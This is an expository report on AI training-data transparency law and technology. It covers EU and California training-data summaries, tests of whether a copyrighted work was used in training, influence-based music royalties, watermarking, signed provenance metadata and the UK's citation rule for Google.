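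### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four European summaries of training data and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper scored each document on up to 242 points, depending on which parts of the form applied. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether readers can find and understand it.

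| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document omitted whole sections. Its answer to a question about whether the company had trained on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as the legal summary, so its low score may be slightly unfair.

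A high score can also be misleading. The form requires very little detail about licensed data, which is the only kind Bria AI reports using, and the scoring ignores questions that don't apply. Bria's summary could therefore get an A for usefulness while disclosing much less about its sources than the Apertus summary does.

Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to comply. A large company has more sources to document than a small open project, but it also has more staff, and the form lets it describe many of its sources in general terms. It also has more to lose in court if it names them, so the size of the task seems a weaker excuse than the legal risk. In March, an AI Office official said that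 larger providers had been hesitant to share information while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the count had risen to 39. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) estimates that about 20 models still lacked a summary, not counting those with the 2027 deadline. The approaching fines probably contributed to the increase, though companies also released new models during those months. Later in August, Euractiv still described many developers' disclosures as sketchy or missing.

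The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers out of 100, covers more than these two laws do. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. Orr cites its finding that the composition of training data, especially how developers acquire the data, remains among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

### Why a full summary may not be enough

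Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three gaps between publishing a summary and achieving its purpose. The *specification gap* is between a law's aims and the information it requires. For each aim, the researchers worked out the minimum a developer would have to disclose.

| Aim | What would serve it | Do the summaries provide it? |
|---|---|---|
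| Choosing a product that doesn't use personal data | A statement of whether the training data include any | Yes in California, partly in the EU |
| Finding out whether one's own work or data was used | An answer about that particular item | No |
| Judging whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or the whole dataset | No |

The second aim matters most to copyright holders, and proposals for lists of individual works are meant to serve it. The third may be of little use on its own. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data don't guarantee a fair model, and that a developer can make a fair model from unrepresentative data, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented groups.

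The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what companies are made to do. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is much harder than showing that the developer used her work. An honest disclosure could also help copyright holders sue, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringed. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer to risk the smaller penalty for not disclosing.

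Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which are often cited as a model for AI. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but statements such as "between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens" are too general for outsiders to check by testing the model. Methods for proving technically that a summary is true are still at an early stage.

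Even accurate summaries may not change how developers behave, a problem Shen and colleagues call the *impact gap*. Readers may not understand the summaries, or may have no better product to switch to if every good model was trained on copyrighted text. Companies can also over-report. When American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more products listed it, because listing it unnecessarily was less risky than omitting it. A developer could similarly declare that every dataset "may include" copyrighted and personal material.

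The researchers recommend a standard format and disclosures aimed at journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The European form already makes this easier, since its standard questions allow AI Accountability Lab to compare 38 summaries. California's notices are free-form, so anyone who wanted to score them in the same way would first have to create a form.

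### The choices behind a list

Orr objects that even a complete list of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why they were included. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers but haven't revealed how the crawlers select pages. Research suggests that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. A list of the sites a crawler found wouldn't show the rule that made it miss others. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to turn improvised decisions into a coherent account, so readers can't see what a developer might have done differently.

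For example, the European form would not show that Steerling-8B's training data contained too little mathematics and code, because the form doesn't require developers to state the mix of sources or explain why they chose it.

A developer's reasons for selecting data are harder to standardise than a list of sources, and a company can invent good reasons later. If regulators want those reasons, the most reliable evidence would probably be records made when the data was selected, such as the filtering code and the results of small trial runs. Developers would have an even stronger claim to keep these records secret than the list of sources, so an inspector might have to read them in confidence.

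### Making a summary from attribution records

A summary describes a whole body of training data, so neither law requires training-data attribution. A trace also can't replace a summary. Ten documents related to a paragraph about index funds, for example, reveal almost nothing about the rest of the data. Combining traces of a million answers wouldn't solve this, because the result would depend on which questions people had asked and would leave out every document that never ranked near the top.

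However, the copy or index of the training data that tracing requires could make a summary much easier to write. Suppose Guide Labs has recorded the length, source dataset and web domain of every chunk of text in Steerling-8B's index, as well as the topic labels. A program could add up the lengths to find the size band, then add them up by dataset to see which datasets exceed 3%. It could also group the crawled chunks by domain, sort the domains by size and print the top tenth. These are ordinary database operations that don't use the model.

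| Item in the European form | What the records would supply | What Guide Labs would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Size and types of content | Total length and the most common topics | A check of the topic labels |
| Large public datasets | Names and sizes | Links |
| Main web domains | The ranked list | Nothing, if every chunk has its domain |
| Licensed and private data | Which chunks came from each dataset | The contracts |
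| User data | Nothing, unless the records mark it | A description of the services that collected it |
| Synthetic data | Which chunks came from a synthetic dataset | The name of the model that wrote them |
| Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Nothing | A description of its crawling and filtering |

The topic labels are imprecise, but they would probably be good enough for a general description such as "scientific text and news". Guide Labs would have to count the text under each topic, because the share of scientific concepts in the model's list may differ from the share of scientific text in the training data.

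The same records would supply several of the details California asks for, including the number and types of data points. They wouldn't show whether the developer had bought a dataset or when the developer first used it. All of this depends on recording each document's source before training. If the developer split the documents without keeping their web addresses, the Steerling index could still find similar text but couldn't produce a list of domains.

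Guide Labs may not have to publish a summary under European law. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10²² for Steerling-8B, which is below that level. California's law has no such threshold.

Neither law requires developers to disclose how much each source affects the model, though attribution could in principle provide this information. The European list ranks domains by volume, but a small archive of worked mathematics problems may affect a model's answers more than a huge forum, especially if the developer repeats it many times during training. Influence methods could estimate a source's effect by adding up the effects of its documents, though such estimates are least reliable for large groups of documents.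 Developers could much more easily publish how often they repeated each source.

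## Showing whether a particular work was used

Training-data summaries describe whole datasets, so an illustrator can rarely learn from them whether a developer used one of her drawings. Even if she recognises nothing named in a summary, someone may have copied the drawing to a site that the developer did use. Most artists seem not to know whether their work was used. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, cites a survey for the UK government in which 22% of artists reported that developers had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure.

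### What a rights holder has to prove

The illustrator might try to prove membership (a copy of the drawing was in the training data), memorisation (the model can reproduce it) or influence (it changed a particular output).

Memorisation is good evidence that a work was in a model's training data, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long and distinctive work it was never trained on. But a model may memorise nothing from a work its developer used. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Even the largest models they tested, however, had not memorised most books.

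Under EU law, copying a work into a training set is a reproduction, which needs the owner's permission unless the exception for text and data mining applies. The illustrator therefore has to prove both that her drawing was in the training set and that the developer ignored her opt-out or got the drawing unlawfully. How far the exception covers generative AI is unsettled. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) listed a case on how to interpret the exception, C-250/25, as pending before the Court of Justice.

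In the United States, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law, anyone who violates one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer. Copying is one of those rights, so whether a work was in the training data matters here too, but the developer can argue that the copying was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use and that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. A book qualified if it was among the pirated copies and met conditions such as registration, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's models.

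Influence is not part of the test for infringement in either legal system. A developer can infringe by copying a drawing that has no detectable effect on any output, and anyone may lawfully learn from another artist's style. Influence could matter later in an American case, when the court sets damages, because the copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement".

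### Song lyrics on request

In the leading case on memorisation, GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT would print in response to simple prompts asking for the words or refrain of a named song. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

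Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found the lyrics were reproduced both in the model and in its answers to users. The court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not lyrics that the model has memorised. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. The court disagreed, so GEMA could rely on the outputs without locating the lyrics among the model's billions of parameters.

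This is about the best evidence an outsider can get, since anyone could repeat the prompts and compare the answers with the published lyrics. But OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics, so the court didn't have to decide whether the outputs alone would have proved that they were in the training data. The ruling of 11 November 2025 may still be overturned, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

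That same month, an English court took a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. A rights holder may therefore also need evidence of where a model was trained, which prompting the model will not reveal.

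Prompting also can't show which copy of a work the developer used. Famous lyrics are on hundreds of websites, some licensed and some not, and the model's answer would be the same whichever website the developer copied them from. In *Bartz*, the result depended on whether a book was bought or pirated. The method works better for famous works, since models tend to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. The model probably wouldn't reproduce the illustrator's drawing, which is on one website with forty pages, however she phrased the request.

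### Testing for membership from outside

When a model can't reproduce a work, researchers can use membership tests, which rely on subtler signs that the work was in the training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was included. But the loss may also be low because the text is predictable or because other writers have quoted it. Stronger tests therefore compare the loss with that of reference models, some trained with the text and some without.

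Even strong tests work poorly on language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For many individual texts, the result depended so much on randomness in training that it was no better than a coin toss.

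Suppose a test flags 15% of the works a developer used and 5% of those it didn't. A publisher runs it on 1,000 books, half of which the developer used. The test correctly flags 75 books, wrongly flags 25 and misses 425. A quarter of the flags would be wrong, and a court couldn't tell whether the flag on a particular book was one of them.

The publisher in this example knows the error rates, but nobody knows them for a commercial model. This problem is central to the argument of *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues. To learn how often a test wrongly indicates that a work was used, one would have to run it on models trained in the same way without that work. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if they did.

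Researchers have often used texts published after a model's training ended as examples of works it wasn't trained on. But newer texts also differ from older ones in other ways, such as the events they mention. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that methods that never consult the model could beat the published tests on such data. A financial journalist who compared her columns from 2022 with those from 2026 might therefore detect only that they were written at different times.

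Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof. One is to get the model to reproduce a long passage, as GEMA did. The other is to plant a random text in advance. The journalist could generate 1,000 random sentences, choose one at random, hide it on her website and keep the other 999 private. Later she measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer never used her site, the published sentence is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, because she chose it at random. If she counts a place among the ten lowest losses as proof of use, her false-positive rate is therefore 1%.

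Planting text to show that a work was used requires access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide, and it can't help with works that were already online. The planted text also has to leave a detectable trace in the model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues put invented sentences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Sentences of medium length went undetected even after 100 repetitions. Longer ones repeated about 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. A developer who removes duplicate text before training would delete most of those repetitions.

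A large publisher can do better by testing its whole collection, because weak signals from many documents add up. Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several tests over whole collections in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) and reported no false positives on parts of a well-known public dataset. The method needs unpublished texts of the same kind for comparison, such as a newspaper's unused drafts. It shows that the developer used the collection but can't show that it used any particular article.

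### Making the developer answer

Developers could settle most of these questions by searching their own files, and several legislatures have considered making them do it.

The most demanding proposal is in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March. Parliament wrote that transparency "must consist of an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content", but only in a recital, which is part of the preamble. In the paragraphs addressed to the Commission, it asked more vaguely for "transparency and source documentation", perhaps through the EU's intellectual property office. Parliament also asked for a rebuttable presumption, under which courts would assume that a developer that failed to meet the transparency duties had used the work, unless the developer proved otherwise. That might help the illustrator more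 than a list would, since she could win without technical evidence about the model.

The European Parliament adopted the non-binding resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In its reply, the European Commission pointed to its existing template for summaries and promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms", but did not commit to an itemised list.

Two American bills were pending in June 2026, when Kochetkov finished collecting documents. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records to identify their own works. The CLEAR Act would make developers file a notice for each work, and the US Copyright Office would publish the notices in a database. The illustrator could search that database herself, but to use the TRAIN Act she would first need reason to suspect a particular developer.

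California's AB 412 got further before it stalled. Its last version, in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would have let rights owners submit the registration numbers of their works through a developer's website. The developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets and list any of the works it had used. The search would have had to find "exact or substantially similar copies", including cropped or resized pictures. Damages would have started at $1,000 for each day of delay, although a developer could have avoided a lawsuit by answering within 30 days of a warning. A Senate committee held the bill on 13 August 2026 and the two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

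The bill would have settled whether a work was in the training data by matching the work against stored data, which doesn't require analysing the model. A similarity index performs the same kind of search, but its query is the chatbot's answer instead of the owner's work. A company with a searchable copy of its training data could therefore have reused much of its search software.

The UK government hasn't decided whether to legislate. In March 2026 it abandoned its earlier preference for a copyright exception for data mining with an opt-out, and announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan then asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. The government replied on 27 August that the review would look at best practice on "input transparency" (disclosure of what goes into a model) and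 inform any decision on such a duty.

Japan's government has preferred a voluntary code. Under a draft published in December 2025, companies would follow the code's principles or explain why they don't. A rights holder preparing legal action could ask whether the training data included material from a particular web address. Developers can easily check an address if they kept their crawl records, but a search for the illustrator's own address would miss a copy of her drawing on somebody else's site.

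### The case against lists of works

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls this kind of duty impossible to meet. In its letter against AB 412, EFF (2026) points out that nobody can search US copyright registrations automatically and in bulk. Owners often register photographs or newspaper articles in groups, with little information about each item. One picture on Flickr may be registered while the next isn't, and an owner can register a work after the developer has checked.

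These are strong objections to the 28 May version that EFF was addressing, which it describes as requiring developers to compile a list on their own initiative. The later version made the owner supply the registration numbers, so developers no longer had to find out who owned each work. But BSA (2026), a software industry group, objects that a number doesn't lead to the work itself. The bill also stated that owners didn't have to send a copy in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have received a number and a title but no content to search for in its training data. A low-resolution image or a few sample pages would probably have solved this in most cases, and the bill did let developers ask for additional information they reasonably needed.

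EFF also argues that the duty is unnecessary, because uncertainty about training data hasn't kept rights holders out of court. That is a fair description of newspapers and record companies, but it is less convincing for an illustrator, who would have to pay a lawyer before learning whether she had a case. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* objects instead that the bill would favour large rights owners, because they are better equipped to sue under it.

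Federal law may also block a state bill such as AB 412. EFF warns that the Copyright Act overrides state rules on the same subject. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said at a hearing recorded by CalMatters that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained". A court might accept that a duty to answer questions differs from a copyright, but no court has ruled on this.

Adam Buick argues more generally in *Copyright and AI Training Data—Transparency to the Rescue?* (2025) that disclosure only helps people who have a right to enforce. If an illustrator never opted out, or opted out in a way the law doesn't recognise, she would only learn from a perfect list that the developer had used her drawing lawfully. Buick considers transparency necessary but not sufficient, and thinks the EU's duties will do little for individual rights holders as long as the opt-out works badly.

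Part of the secrecy problem has a practical solution. Kochetkov proposes that developers record every work when they collect it, along with the date and the legal basis for using it. An independent auditor would inspect the record in confidence, and the public would see only totals. The illustrator would depend on the auditor to find her drawing, but a competitor couldn't copy the developer's choice of data.

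### Forty legal documents and no measure of influence

All these proposals concern membership. To study what copyright policy requires more widely, Kochetkov collected 40 laws, bills, judgments and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mainly from the EU and the United States, with others from the UK, China and international bodies. He divided them into 835 passages and labelled each with one or more of eight predefined categories, such as "transparency and traceability" and "distribution of responsibility". In his discussion of transparency, he concludes that none of the 40 documents requires "any measure of a work's influence on model outputs".

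Kochetkov chose the documents and labeled them alone, and nobody repeated the work to check it. Those limits weaken his percentages, such as the finding that the United States pays the least attention to re-examining its own assumptions. They matter less for the conclusion about influence, because none of the eight categories he used as labels covers it. That conclusion is about what the texts contain, so a single counterexample would refute it, and there is none among the laws and bills on training data described here. But Kochetkov left out data protection law and studied only the use of works in training, so his survey can't rule out a duty elsewhere.

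### Paying by contribution

A contract can require an AI company to trace its outputs to particular works, although no law does. STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for about 100,000 music creators, introduced a licence for AI companies in September 2025 that bases some payments on how works influence outputs. Desmarais (2025) reports that the first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the company to hire an approved firm to determine which recordings and works influenced each generated song, and to what extent. STIM's preferred firm is Sureel.

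STIM splits the payment for training equally among all works in the licence, which requires only a list of members. It splits the payment for generated songs according to attribution or, where attribution isn't reliable enough, according to how the AI service used the works in its training data.

The choice of method can change who gets paid. Suppose a generated ballad earns €100 and is connected to only three songs in the training data: a famous ballad, a close cover of it, and an obscure folk song from which the model learned an unusual rhythm. The table gives invented figures for each song's similarity to the new ballad and for how much the model's loss on the new ballad would rise if the developer removed that song and retrained.

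| Song | Similarity | Paid by similarity | Rise in loss if removed alone | Paid by influence | Paid by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous ballad | 0.90 | €45 | 0.02 | €20 | €35 |
| Cover | 0.88 | €44 | 0.02 | €20 | €35 |
| Folk song | 0.22 | €11 | 0.06 | €60 | €30 |

Each song's share of the payment is its score divided by the total for all three. The folk singer gets €11 by similarity and €60 by influence. The influence figures look odd because the model learns nearly the same thing from the ballad and its cover, so removing either one changes little while the other remains. If removing both would raise the loss by 0.14, their combined effect would be more than twice that of the folk song, even though the pair looks less important when each song is measured separately.

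The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, corrects for this. It is calculated by adding the songs to the training data in every possible order and averaging what each song contributes. The cover lowers the loss by 0.12 if it comes before the famous ballad and by 0.02 if it comes after, so its average is 0.07. The famous ballad's average is also 0.07 and the folk song's is 0.06, as shown in the last column. Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed paying copyright owners on this principle in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024). The method is hard to apply because it requires training a separate model for every possible combination of songs, which means eight models for three songs and more than a million for 20.

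Each rule also creates its own incentives. If similarity determines payment, someone can upload ten imitations of a hit and collect on all of them. The imitations earn almost nothing if payment depends on each song's individual influence, but they also reduce the payment for the original. In a real catalogue, influence can be spread across a long list of songs. If the ten most influential songs account for 1% of the total influence and receive all the money, they are paid 100 times their share.

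There is little evidence that any commercial method gets the shares right. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, states that each output "can be traced back to the human-created works that influenced it". STIM is more careful in its answer to its members, where it calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and plans to collect monthly analyses at first to evaluate the technology. *AI-tribution*, a research tool by Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026), shows how easily influence is confused with similarity. It is meant to help people learn how training data influenced a generated song, but it does this by showing them the most similar songs. The 26 participants in the study liked it very much, which is encouraging for a music discovery tool but doesn't show whether it could divide royalties.

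Sureel's independence is now in question as well. CISAC describes the licence as requiring "neutral, third-party attribution technology", but Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner, one of the largest record companies, is buying the firm. Warner earns royalties from music and would own the company that calculates other people's royalties. It also has a licensing deal with the AI music company Suno, and Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Warner's artists will share in revenue from Suno's newest models.

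Paying creators for recorded use avoids the need to estimate how much each work influenced an output. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes a system that logs every time an AI system fetches a creator's content. Each creator's share depends on the number of requests, the type of request and the amount of data sent. Anyone with the log can check the calculation. But for requests of the same type, a 5,000-byte article earns ten times as much as a 500-byte poem, regardless of how much each contributed to the answer. The system also can't pay for works that a developer copied before the system existed. The researchers tested only its speed, using ten invented creators.

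The law firm Venable (2026) observes that music markets already run on samples, proxies and negotiated rules, so attribution may not have to be exact to be useful. That seems right but incomplete. Songwriters have long accepted royalties based on samples of radio play, but a collecting society can check those samples by counting every song on a few stations for a week, and random errors tend to even out over the years. If an attribution method is biased towards covers over folk songs, the same error will recur every month. To detect that bias, somebody would have to retrain the model without some of the songs, which may be affordable for a small model trained on a licensed catalogue. STIM could require that test before approving an attribution firm.

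## Labelling AI output and naming its sources

A royalty based on influence relies on an estimate of what a model learned from each song. Other facts about an output can be recorded by software as the model produces it, with no estimate needed, including that an AI system made the output and which web pages the system fetched beforehand. Recent rules in the European Union, California and the United Kingdom deal with one or the other of these two facts.

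### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so both must now comply. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for training-data summaries.

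The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider must both mark AI output and give people a means of finding the marks. The guidelines exclude source code, spelling corrections and translations, but an AI-written summary needs a mark.

Readers can't see these marks, so Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deep fakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, a newspaper can print an AI-written article about pensions without a label if its editor has checked the article and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

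A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes how to comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises the main commitments for providers. Providers attach digitally signed metadata to their output and embed an imperceptible watermark. They may also log outputs or "fingerprints" (short numerical summaries that software can compare with a suspect file). They keep existing metadata marks in content fed into their systems, and their terms forbid users to strip the metadata deliberately. The law firm Bristows notes that free-form text is an exception to the rule about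 combining several techniques.

IPTC also points out that no existing technique meets all of the Act's criteria: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Because detectors aren't interoperable, fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for instance with a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector.

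### How a watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues, describes a simple watermark for text. Before picking each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token. If "index" and "tracker" are about equally likely after "low-cost", and only "index" is green, the bonus makes "index" more likely.

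A detector with the key can check a text without the model by repeating the divisions and counting the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. The odds of 140 or more being green by chance are roughly one in 100 million.

The watermark is weaker where the model has little choice. After "past performance does not guarantee future", the next word will be "results" whether it is green or red, so the standard warning at the end of the investment advice carries almost no mark. Short texts are also hard to judge. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 70%, but chance alone produces a count that high about 6% of the time.

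Paraphrasing removes the mark because it changes both the tokens and their neighbours. Suppose another chatbot rewrites the 200 tokens and only 50 still follow the same token as before. About 35 of those will be green, as will about 75 of the other 150, for a total of 110. About one in eleven human-written paragraphs would score that high. Someone can also forge a mark. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev spent less than $50 querying a watermarked model and learned enough about its rules to remove or imitate the watermark, with an average success rate above 80%.

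Google's watermark, SynthID, favours some tokens in a different way. Google tested it on nearly 20 million chatbot replies and found that users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally. A picture's watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, which can survive a screenshot or moderate cropping. It is less likely to survive if someone adds noise to the picture and has an image model reconstruct it, an attack that Xuandong Zhao and colleagues tested in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023).

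### How signed metadata works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, develops the leading standard for signed metadata. IPTC writes that this standard is the only technology that meets the code's description, although the code doesn't name it. Massin (2026) confirms in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google is adopting the standard alongside SynthID.

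Suppose the chatbot also draws a chart of fund returns. The software then does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements, for example that a generative model created the picture and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single pixel.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with the company's private key.
4. It attaches the result to the file, with a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

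The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the certificate. If both checks pass, the company signed these statements about this exact picture. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record and keep the earlier one, which gives the picture a history.

Signed metadata is hard to change secretly but easy to remove. A screenshot contains only the pixels, and many websites delete metadata when a user uploads a picture. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show that a person made the picture. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the metadata is accurate, so a viewer still has to trust the company that signed it. Combining signed metadata with a watermark helps, because the metadata can hold more information and the watermark is harder to lose.

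### California's rewritten law

The California AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and on 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which rewrote much of it with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes. The law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

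Providers must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure must include, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. SB 1000 also requires it to include whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Signed metadata alone would probably fail this test, since a screenshot removes it.

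Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. A Californian looking at an AI-made picture may therefore see no sign of its origin unless she uses the provider's free checking tool. SB 1000 renames this tool from an "AI detection tool" to an AI "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool looks for the provider's own marks and can't recognise AI content in general.

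If a provider knows that a licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

These disclosure rules don't cover text, so they wouldn't require a mark on the paragraph about index funds. European law would.

### Why a list of training data can't replace a mark

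California's disclosure identifies the system that made a picture. The European mark can contain less, because Article 50(2) concerns only whether the content is artificial. According to the European Commission, providers don't have to keep a full record of the content's origin and later changes. Neither the disclosure nor the mark has to identify the system's training data.

Training-data attribution would not meet these duties even if it were perfectly accurate, because one can compute it for text that no AI system wrote. If the man with the savings typed his own paragraph about index funds, a similarity search or an influence method would still return a list of training documents. Given that list and the one for the chatbot's paragraph, nobody could tell which paragraph a machine had written.

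The metadata could include a link to the developer's training-data summary, and the code encourages more detailed information about origin. But the link would be the same for every output from a given model.

### How a chatbot cites a web page

A chatbot connected to a search engine can answer the question about savings in several steps. The model first writes a search query, such as "index fund fees long-term returns". The software runs the search, fetches some of the pages and adds extracts to the model's input, each with a label. The model writes its answer from this input and cites an extract by putting its label after a sentence. The software then turns the labels into links.

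The developer can log each of these steps, including the exact text the model received. Such a log would show whether the page was part of the input, whereas researchers have to estimate a training document's influence.

However, the log doesn't show that the model used the page. The model may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a page that agreed. Jonas Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this sense. A developer can test for it in seconds by removing the page and running the model again. The same test on a training document would require retraining the model. Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting pages later, so the cited page can't have shaped the original wording.

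### The UK's rule for Google

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a citation requirement on Google. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and give users a clear way to reach that content. Google had until 3 December to comply.

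This duty covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are part of Google's search engine, but not the separate Gemini assistant. The man with the savings would benefit only if he asked his question in Google Search.

The CMA's draft guidance referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to a response, which is close to requiring a measure of influence. Google objected that such content was inherently difficult to determine, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped the phrase in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), citing its ambiguity and "the technical challenges of identifying which sources" meet it. The decision is a useful precedent because the CMA found that it could still require attribution without a measure of contribution.

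Google must explain its method for attributing content. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to publish how it chooses which content to attribute, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can report mistakes. The CMA decided against a special complaints procedure, partly because Google's index covers several billion websites.

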